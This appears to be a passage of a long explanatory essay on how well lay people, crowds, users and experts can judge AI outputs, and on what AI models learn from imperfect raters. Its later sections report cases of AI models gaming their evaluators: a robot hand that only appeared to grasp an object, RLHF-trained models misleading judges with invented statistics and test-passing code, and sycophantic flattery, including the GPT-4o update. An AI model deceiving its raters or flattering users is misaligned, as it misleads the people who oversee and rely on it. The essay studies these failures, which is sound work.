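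Raters may also adjust their effort to the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modeled a company that pays a bonus to raters who pass. As the test becomes more accurate, a rater has reason to work just hard enough to pass. This keeps her close to the pass mark, where luck matters most. In the model, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. It would shrink exponentially if the rater's effort were fixed.

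Liu and colleagues recommend test questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. They picked pairs of answers for which a reward model predicted people's preference with the highest confidence. In an experiment with 90 raters, they compared these questions with a common attention check, an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got all the test questions right were more accurate on the remaining work than the other raters, and this gap was larger with the realistic questions.

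Questions like these detect inattention better than ignorance. A careful rater with a false belief about honey will pass if none of the questions is about honey. The answer key could even contain the false belief, because the reward model used to create it was trained on human preferences and may assign high confidence to a popular mistake. The dietitian would then be marked wrong for answering correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts check the final set, which should catch some of these errors.

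### Sentences and news stories

Crowds do well on tasks that most people can do. In *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected labels for five language tasks through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In one task, raters scored the emotions expressed in headlines, and it took an average of four lay raters to match the quality of one expert's labels. In a second task, raters decided whether one sentence followed from another. The majority vote of ten raters matched the established answer 89.7% of the time, just below the 91% to 96% agreement among experts.

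Any fluent reader has the knowledge these tasks require. Checking news often takes research as well, so a more recent result is surprising. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 lay Americans rated only headlines and opening sentences. Small crowds, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. MIT News reports a cost of about $0.90 per story.

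That isn't an especially demanding standard, since all three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only about half of the articles. Political balance probably helps because Democrats and Republicans tend to make different mistakes about political news, some of which cancel out. Balance doesn't help with a false story that both parties find plausible. The study judged crowds against the fact-checkers' verdicts, so it shows that crowds can match professionals but not how often either was right.

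### Rating surgeons from video

Surgery is the closest well-studied parallel to judging a robot that cooks or a car that drives itself, because raters watch a practical task and score how well someone does it. In many studies, raters use a checklist called GEARS to give surgeons who operate with a robot up to five points each for depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, gentleness and control of the robot.

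Early results were encouraging. Ghani, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring to Improve*, collected 76 video clips of prostate removals by 12 practicing surgeons in Michigan. Twenty-five fellow surgeons supplied 351 ratings in 15 days, while 680 crowdworkers supplied 2,990 in 38 hours. The two groups' scores for general skill had a correlation of 0.78, and the groups consistently agreed on the order of the lower-scoring surgeons. But the fellow surgeons' scores ranged from 15.8 to 21.7, and the crowd's only from 19.2 to 20.9. A hospital could have used the crowd's scores to rank the surgeons but might not have realized how far behind the weakest ones were.

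Crowds had much more trouble with a harder operation. In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023) made 64 clips from videos of eight operations to remove part of the esophagus. More than 30 crowdworkers and two experts rated each clip on a similar checklist. Both groups gave the same average score, 14.34 out of 20, but hardly agreed on which clips were better (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The crowd's scores again fell in a narrow middle range, from 12.84 to 15.63, while the experts' scores ran from 7.5 to 19.5. Averaging 30 people's ratings narrows the range anyway, so the narrow range is less worrying than the low agreement.

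The crowdworkers had watched a training video and taken a test in which they compared a good and a poor surgeon doing exercises outside the operating room. This evidently didn't prepare them to judge a real esophagectomy. The experts' checklist scores had a correlation of 0.76 with a much more detailed assessment of the full operations, compared with 0.19 for the crowd's scores. That comparison favors the experts because the same experts did the detailed assessment.

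In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (2023), Olsen, Konge and colleagues showed 149 Danish volunteers videos of 15 surgeons doing three parts of a simulated prostate removal, and asked whether they would trust each surgeon to operate on them. The volunteers said yes in 49% of their ratings of novices, who had never done robotic surgery, and in 52% of their ratings of surgeons experienced in this operation.

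The volunteers were inconsistent, like the outsiders who labeled driving paths for FluidTest. Their reliability was 0.29, compared with 0.61 for two experienced surgeons. The surgeons had practiced rating together and discussed their disagreements, while the volunteers received only written explanations, so expertise may not account for the whole gap. Healthcare training didn't seem to help, since the 25 volunteers who had it gave scores slightly further from the surgeons' than the rest did.

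The volunteers' checklist scores were slightly more informative than their answers about trust. On average, they scored the experienced surgeons above the novices on all three parts of the operation, though the difference was statistically significant for only one. With five surgeons in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two groups apart.

Olsen and colleagues think that earlier crowds did better because they watched people with very different levels of skill do simple exercises, such as moving pegs. But Ghani and colleagues' crowd also watched practicing surgeons remove prostates. Olsen and colleagues point out that the surgeons who rated their peers in that study had no standard training in rating, which may have kept their scores closer to the crowd's.

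A commercial service has had similar trouble. In Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues' *Evaluating the evaluators* (2025), 48 surgeons sent videos of gallbladder removals and hernia repairs to C-SATS, which also supplied Ketel and colleagues' crowd. For gallbladder removals, trainees averaged 20.21 points and practicing surgeons 20.25. Scores rose with the number of past operations among practicing surgeons, but not among trainees, who most need the feedback. No experts rated the videos for comparison, and the surgeons chose which ones to send, so the trainees may really have looked about as skilled as the practicing surgeons.

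### Did the scores predict what happened to patients?

Matching experts' scores doesn't guarantee that a crowd can predict outcomes. If experts' scores correlate at 0.4 with patients' results, and the crowd's scores correlate at 0.78 with the experts', the crowd's correlation with the results could be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.89. It depends on whether the crowd picks up the part of the experts' judgment that predicts those results.

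Experts can recognize differences in skill that are linked to patient outcomes. Medical Xpress (2013) reports a study in which surgeons rated videos of their colleagues. Patients of the low-rated surgeons had complications 14.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the high-rated ones. *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) combined this kind of evidence from seven studies covering 17,932 operations. Higher skill scores were associated with about 63% lower odds of a poor outcome, although the link wasn't significant for several individual outcomes, including death.

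There is less evidence for crowds. UroToday's *Technical Skill Assessment of Surgeons Performing Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2017) describes a conference presentation of a study in which 285 crowdworkers rated videos from 29 Michigan surgeons. After adjustment for patient risk, patients of the eight highest-scoring surgeons were less likely than patients of the seven lowest-scoring to need a catheter replaced or to return to the hospital, but not less likely to lose too much blood. This is evidence that lay scores can predict some outcomes, but the comparison included only 15 surgeons.

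*Feasibility of expert and crowd-sourced review of intraoperative video for quality improvement* tested whether raters could predict from surgical video if a narrowing would develop where surgeons had reconnected the tube from a kidney. Neither 2,142 crowdworkers nor five experienced surgeons could. The study had only 18 videos, too few to rule out a modest ability in either group, and adding raters doesn't make up for having so few operations.

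Experts have also failed in more recent studies. *Bariatric Surgeons Are Unable to Predict Complications Based on Surgical Video* (DuCoin, 2025) summarizes a test in which specialists watched videos of 25 stomach operations, 13 of which led to complications. They correctly predicted whether there would be a complication 47.3% of the time. *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026) found no link between experts' skill scores and complications in 164 complex operations. The analysis adjusted for the length of the operation, which may have hidden part of the effect of skill if less skilled surgeons cause complications partly by taking longer.

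Predicting one patient's outcome is also much harder than comparing surgeons' complication rates. Even the low-rated surgeons in the study that Medical Xpress reports had no complications in 85.5% of cases, so a perfect judge of skill couldn't have told which of their patients would have them. A robot's developer would face the same problem when checking raters' scores against a few accidents.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

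It is harder to assume that raters judge independently now that they can get their answers from the same AI. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked crowdworkers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used an LLM. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use LLMs and making it harder to copy and paste cut LLM use by about half.

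Both studies involved writing, so they don't show how many raters use AI to choose between two answers. A rater in a hurry doesn't need AI for that, because he can click one at random. But a conscientious rater who doesn't understand two long answers about diabetes might well ask a chatbot which is better.

Suppose four of nine raters do this with the same chatbot, and the other five are each right 70% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, all five others must be right to outvote it, which happens 17% of the time. When it is right, only one of the five needs to be right, which happens 99.8% of the time. If the chatbot is right about 90% of items, the majority is right about 91% of the time, slightly more often than with nine independent raters.

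The developer would therefore see no drop in average accuracy. But most of the remaining mistakes would be the chatbot's, and if the model under review makes them too, the developer would have paid nine people and still missed the errors it most needed them to find. Test questions with obvious answers wouldn't reveal that these raters used a chatbot either, since a good chatbot would answer such questions correctly.

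### Users as raters

Developers can also collect labels from users, who already know what they wanted from an answer. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which she prefers. A company can't easily add test questions to her conversations, and she loses nothing by clicking at random.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from models of different strength. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while a careless one should choose each about equally. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answers with probability μ, the chance that a particular user does so is

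1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2),

where η is her attentiveness, from 0 for random clicks to 1 for full attention. With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a random clicker about 25 times. Cai and Li estimate η with the same kind of repeated calculation that Dawid and Skene used, then drop the least attentive users' labels.

In one test, they trained a model on the choices of 400 simulated users, with 50 comparisons each. Its answers beat the original model's 63% of the time when they used all the labels, and 67% of the time when they kept only the most attentive 80% of users. A reward model made the users' careful choices and their careless choices were random, so no user could be attentive but mistaken.

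The method can misjudge the users who know the most. A nurse who asks a chatbot about drug doses may prefer the weaker model's plain answers because she notices mistakes in the stronger model's more polished ones. If she chose each model about half the time, the method would treat her as clicking at random and might discard her labels.

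## When do lay people judge better than experts?

Most of the comparisons so far scored lay people by how closely they matched experts, so a lay judge who was right when the expert was wrong counted as mistaken. The clearest examples of a lay judge knowing better than an expert come from questions about what she herself wants.

### What the user wants

Researchers who test psoriasis drugs often measure the percentage by which the affected area of skin shrinks. *It's not evidence, it's insight* reports that patients told NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service in England should offer, that they cared whether the psoriasis was visible. A drug could clear most of a patient's skin but leave the patch on her face. A dermatologist who measured that improvement correctly would still need the patient to say which patch matters.

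Doctors often misjudge their patients' priorities. *Priorities of patients with multimorbidity and of clinicians*, a review of research on people with several long-term conditions, found five studies that compared the two groups' rankings. Three reported low agreement, with kappas of 0.18 and 0.11 in two of them. The other two reported high agreement, but at least one used a loose standard. In that study, agreement meant that one of the doctor's top two conditions fell in the same disease group as the patient's own choice, which was true for 55% of patients.

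These disagreements can affect serious decisions. In *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, a study of advanced pancreatic cancer, doctors' preferences largely matched those of patients who wanted cancer drugs, but matched much less often when patients wanted only relief from symptoms. Recruitment may partly explain this, because doctors were unlikely to offer the decision aid to people who clearly needed only symptom relief. Still, a developer who asked only oncologists to label answers about late-stage cancer might train a chatbot to favor treatment that some patients don't want.

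The same authority covers smaller matters, such as how much a family will spend on dinner or whether a passenger prefers the slower, smoother road. This is why the lay users who asked for affordable food contributed something the dietitians couldn't.

But people can have authority over their aims without knowing how to achieve them. The review of patients' priorities describes a small study in which 12 of 15 participants would refuse a drug for joint pain if it raised their risk of a heart attack by 10%. Their refusal deserves respect, and they could refuse because the researchers had told them about the risk. If a chatbot had recommended the drug without mentioning the risk, the same 12 people might have preferred that answer, and their preference labels would then have recorded the opposite of what they wanted.

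Patients may gain something simply from getting the treatment they prefer. In *Receiving preferred treatments may improve low back pain outcomes*, people who got their preferred treatment improved by 4.64 points more on a disability scale than people who didn't. That difference is well short of the 12.72 points that counts as a meaningful change. The researchers didn't assign treatments at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

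This argument applies to users more than to hired raters. A woman with diabetes has authority over her own dinners, but a paid rater reading her question has to guess her aims. A dietitian also has to guess, but has probably met more people with diabetes. A relative who knows the woman well may guess better than either.

### What the sheep farmers knew

Lay people may also know facts that experts have missed. The standard example comes from Cumbria, in northwest England, where rain in May 1986 brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne (1992) interviewed hill farmers there about the government scientists who advised them.

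In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep for three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains the reasoning. A lamb gets rid of about half its caesium every 12 days. Officials had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram, and the limit was 1,000. After 21 days, such a lamb should have had

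1,500 × (1/2)^(21/12) ≈ 446 becquerels per kilogram.

This works only if the lamb is eating clean grass. The scientists had relied on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it out of the grass. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up again and the sheep kept eating it. The last restrictions in Britain ended in June 2012, 26 years after the accident.

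The farmers foresaw some of the scientists' other mistakes. The scientists tested whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium by spreading it on plots of hillside and fencing sheep in. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but there was so little of this grass that one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days".

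But the farmers didn't discover the mistake about the soil. It came out over the next two years, as people urgently tried to find out why caesium levels were still high. Many farmers thought instead that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site that had had a serious reactor fire in 1957. They had reason to suspect it, since the farms still under restriction formed a crescent near the site and the authorities had been secretive about the fire.

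The scientists replied that the caesium's isotope ratio matched Chernobyl's. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of 137 to 134 rises with age. It was about 2 to 1 in the fresh fallout and about 10 to 1 in typical material from Sellafield. Only about half of the caesium later turned out to have come from Chernobyl, and the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Both sides had been too sure, and experience with sheep couldn't have settled the question, because nobody can tell isotopes apart by sight.

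Wynne wanted to know why the farmers distrusted the scientists and didn't count how often each side was right, so the interviews can't show how reliable the farmers' judgment was overall.

It is also doubtful whether the farmers were lay judges. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction and call such people "experience-based experts", who belong to small specialist groups. Collins and Evans also point out that experience alone doesn't make someone an expert, since a person can have a great deal of experience of lying in bed. The farmers could count as domain experts on the definition used here, because they had a long record of keeping sheep alive on those hills and knowledge that a shopper who bought the lamb did not have.

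Collins and Evans conclude that the scientists should have added the farmers' knowledge to their own. This requires only one side to understand the other's work well enough to discuss it properly, an ability they call interactional expertise. The farmers didn't need to learn radiochemistry if the scientists were willing to learn about sheep. Something like this happened later, when farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them. Meanwhile, experts worked out that even people who ate a lot of the lamb would receive a very low dose, and that assessment helped to end the restrictions.

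An AI can make the same mistake as the scientists. For example, a chatbot may tell a cook who lives high in the mountains to boil beans for a time that works at sea level. Water boils at a lower temperature where she lives, so beans take longer to cook, and she will know from experience that the time is too short. But unless someone has taught her, she may not know that home canning at that altitude needs higher pressure to be safe.

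### Whether a beginner can follow it

Experts can be poor judges of how hard a task is for a beginner. In 1999 the researcher Pamela Hinds published experiments on how well people predict beginners' performance, including on tasks with a mobile phone. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells online courses, the more expertise people had, the more they underestimated how long beginners would take. Asking the experts to recall how long they had taken to learn didn't help, and neither did giving them a list of common problems that beginners face.

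People can lose a beginner's view without years of training. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated how many novices would know each answer. Their own knowledge distorted their estimates. A lay rater who reads ten answers about the same task may therefore become a worse stand-in for someone who has read none.

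Suppose a chatbot explains how to change a flat tire but doesn't say to loosen the wheel nuts before raising the car. A mechanic may miss the omission because he loosens them without thinking, but a beginner following the instructions will notice it when the wheel turns with the wrench.

She may not notice that the instructions also fail to say the jack must stand on firm, level ground. If she changes the tire on a soft verge and the car happens to stay up, she will probably report, correctly, that the instructions were easy to follow, but the next driver who follows them could be badly hurt.

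Watching beginners is also more useful than asking their opinion. A beginner who only reads the instructions may misjudge how long the job will take, just as the mechanic would. The developer could learn much more by timing her while she changes a flat tire, with the mechanic standing by.

### Doctors who use AI

Experts don't necessarily use an AI's advice well, even in their own field. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The two-point difference between the groups of doctors could easily be due to chance. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives it a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8 points, and notes that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory.

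Later trials found more benefit. In a trial of 92 doctors, GPT-4 raised scores on questions about managing patients by 6.5 points, though doctors using it took about two minutes longer per case. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 designed to work through a diagnosis with a doctor, and doctors who used it did better than doctors with conventional resources. But *AI Consilium* (2026) points out that doctors working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

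The problem persists with a newer model. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six patients. GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. The chat records show that the doctors often left out good suggestions GPT-5.4 had made. If they had added all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's answers in those chats.

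The scoring may exaggerate the doctors' failure. A program checked each plan against a long list of actions that specialists had rated, and it scored omissions strictly. A doctor could therefore lose points for not writing down advice she would have given the patient anyway.

Doctors also accept some bad suggestions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions, then saw an AI's answers and sources and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that the AI was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by always copying it.

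The doctors did show some judgment. They switched to the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and it was wrong. Of those 48 cases, they kept their answer in 23 of the 25 where they saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it.

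Some specialists do better. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the AI's responses. When they worked with the AI, they usually caught such errors and made fewer mistakes overall than without it.

This evidence is a good reason not to assume that a doctor will catch an AI's mistakes, but it doesn't show that patients are better at catching them. In the study by Bean and colleagues, lay people who used a chatbot did about 60 points worse than the chatbots alone at naming a relevant condition. The gap for doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues was 16 points. The tests were too different for an exact comparison, but the results don't suggest that knowing less medicine helps. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong AI suggestions cut radiologists' accuracy from about 80% to between 20% and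 46%, with the smallest drop among the most experienced.

### Errors anyone can see

People can recognize some AI mistakes without training. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that at least one AI model had got wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers across 18 models to misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. A second AI judge attributed nearly the same share to misperception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent AI weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people can easily answer.

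The best models now make few of these mistakes, however. The top five in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. People working alone got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three of four people had answered correctly. If those rates hold, when a person and one of these models disagree about such a question, the person is more likely to be wrong.

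People are still worth asking because they tend to fail on different questions than the models do. People did best on pictures and worst on logic, arithmetic and following rules, while the models did worst on pictures and best on arithmetic and rules. People also accept false premises. On a question about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

A person also has to look carefully. In 40% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A person has to count the keys in a picture to notice that a chatbot has counted 11 instead of 12, and people often ask a chatbot so that they don't have to do that work. A blind user who asks what is in a photograph can't check the answer by looking.

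Even when a user can see the mistake, she may need help deciding what to do about it. Suppose a woman photographs her mother's pill organizer and asks a chatbot whether Tuesday evening's compartment is empty. If the chatbot wrongly says yes, she can see the tablet still in it. But she can't tell by looking whether her mother should take that tablet on Wednesday morning, because that depends on the drug.

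## What does an AI learn from judges who miss some of its mistakes?

When someone overlooks a chatbot's mistake, the harm is usually limited to her and the people around her. But if the developer uses her ratings to train the next version, everyone who uses that version may get the same mistake.

Suppose a recipe chatbot makes 20 errors in every 100 recipes. Ten are visible, such as far too much salt, and ten are hidden, such as telling the cook to leave garlic in oil on the counter. Home cooks rate the recipes and catch 90% of the visible errors but only 10% of the hidden ones, so they catch nine visible errors and one hidden one, half of the total.

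The developer then trains the chatbot until it no longer makes the errors the cooks caught, which leaves one visible error and nine hidden ones. The same cooks, if just as careful, would now catch 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 of the remaining 10 errors, or 18%.

| Rounds of training | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Errors the cooks catch | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
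| One | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 18% |
| Two | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 11% |

One round of training halves the chatbot's errors, but the number the cooks catch falls by 82%, so the improvement looks larger in their reports than it is. The remaining errors are also the ones that users are least able to catch themselves.

Real training is less predictable than this example. A chatbot might generalize from the one hidden error the cooks caught and stop making similar ones. It might also learn to write recipes that look right to the cooks, which could add hidden errors.

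### Random mistakes and blind spots

Some mistakes in ratings are random, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. In an early RLHF experiment, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. If raters would otherwise choose the better of two answers 90% of the time, random clicks at this rate lower that to 86%. Raters still choose the better answer far more often than the worse one, and with more labels the developer can measure the difference more precisely.

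More labels don't correct a blind spot that most raters share. Suppose a man with diabetes tells a chatbot that honey won't raise his blood sugar, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with him to one that corrects him. Collecting 10,000 labels would let the developer estimate that percentage precisely, but most raters would still prefer the wrong answer. The Bradley-Terry formula would score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points.

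Training can turn this modest preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this can make a model more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users even when they are wrong. In an idealized version of RLHF, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's score from the reward model and β is how hard the developer pushes the model toward high scores.

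Suppose the chatbot at first agrees with the man in 20% of its answers, and each of those answers scores 0.41 points higher than every answer that corrects him. Each increase of 1 in β then multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.5.

| β | Answers that agree about honey |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The chatbot now almost never gives the correction, even though 40% of raters preferred it. This effect nearly disappears if the model is already so confident in the facts that it rarely agrees with the user. But heavy training can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average, because a few agreeing answers may score exceptionally high.

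Shapira and colleagues found that, for a nontrivial share of test prompts, reward models scored answers that agreed with a false belief higher on average than answers that corrected it. They propose subtracting points from answers that agree with the user, but developers can only penalize a blind spot they already know about.

### A backflip and a robot hand

Training on lay ratings can work well when people can see what matters. For most of the simulated robot tasks in the 2017 experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, then compared pairs of clips that lasted a second or two, taking about three to five seconds per pair. After 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the task's true score.

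The best-known result is a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Google DeepMind (2017) described the feedback as coming from a non-expert, but Christiano and colleagues write that they supplied it themselves. They were experts in machine learning, though recognizing a backflip doesn't take that expertise. Writing a formula that rewards backflips is harder. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours on one, and the resulting backflip was less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

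A simulated robot hand trained on the same kind of feedback was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to raters to be holding it. More raters wouldn't have helped if they all watched from the same angle, and a robotics engineer might have made the same mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to give raters a cue for depth.

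Collecting new ratings during training can correct only the mistakes that judges notice. When Christiano's team collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. A person who saw this could mark it down, whereas the people who saw the robot hand's new behavior approved of it.

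### More convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote computer programs. People judged answers and programs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

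The 35 people who judged the reading answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, and had three minutes per question. Ten students with experience programming in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
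|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the increase. In the first row, raters caught 59% of the wrong answers before training and 35% after, and their overall verdicts became less accurate than coin tosses.

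The raters put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs. But the errors had become harder to find. Before training, the reading model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and sometimes backed a wrong answer with invented statistics that raters found convincing.

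The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available, rather than having people judge its programs, because they had noticed that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests. This was a reasonable imitation of the raters, since it matched their verdicts almost as well as they matched one another's. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the main problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

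The models were small, and the raters had little time. The study also didn't compare people with different levels of skill, so it can't show whether specialists would have resisted the better arguments.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, the trained model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and more often misled readers with technically true statements.

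### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It didn't say how much each change contributed.

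Second, user ratings made the update look ready for release. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impression and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

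A trial that measures approval is unlikely to reveal a problem caused by training on approval. The testers had a different standard, because they were experienced model designers who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave. But none of them explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

User feedback, along with other signals, also helped OpenAI see that something was wrong within two days of completing the rollout. The company began restoring the earlier version the next day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

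### Whether users prefer flattery

Experiments suggest that users reward chatbots for agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who received endorsement rated the chatbot's answers about half a point higher on a seven-point scale and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

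In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They too preferred the answers that took their side. Telling people that an answer came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't make it less influential.

Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so people may have disliked criticism more than they enjoyed flattery. Either way, a model trained on their ratings would learn to agree with them. The half-point preference is small, but training can greatly amplify small preferences, as the honey example illustrates.

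Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated, using an AI classifier to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm that someone's neighbors were persecuting him, or write every message a woman sent to her partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

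Users rated conversations differently when the harm had become apparent. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values got fewer thumbs-up than average and often contained signs of regret. One user wrote of a message Claude had drafted, "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

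This evidence is limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and a thumbs-up may refer to another part of a long exchange. The users also never saw a more careful answer to the same request, so they didn't necessarily prefer the risky one. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common kind of severe distortion appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

A reward model's scores don't have to match users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. They wrote 360 requests that invited bad advice, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. This didn't make harmful influence much more or less common. The other training goals may have offset the users' bias, but they didn't reverse it.

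A user who suspects flattery can't easily test for it by challenging the model, because a model that changes its answer may have found a mistake or may just be deferring to the user. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, even though the question contains no new information.

### What raters expect the AI to do next

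A rater who sees everything in a clip can still teach an AI the wrong behavior. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. In the clip, the car drives the cliff road perfectly and saves time. A rater who expects it always to drive that well will prefer the cliff road. But if the trained car steers slightly less accurately, it may drive off the cliff.

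The team tested this idea with simulated raters and an agent that crossed a small grid with a cliff. When the agent moved at random half the time, it averaged −7.36 after training by raters who knew about the random moves, and −8.45 after training by raters who assumed there were none.

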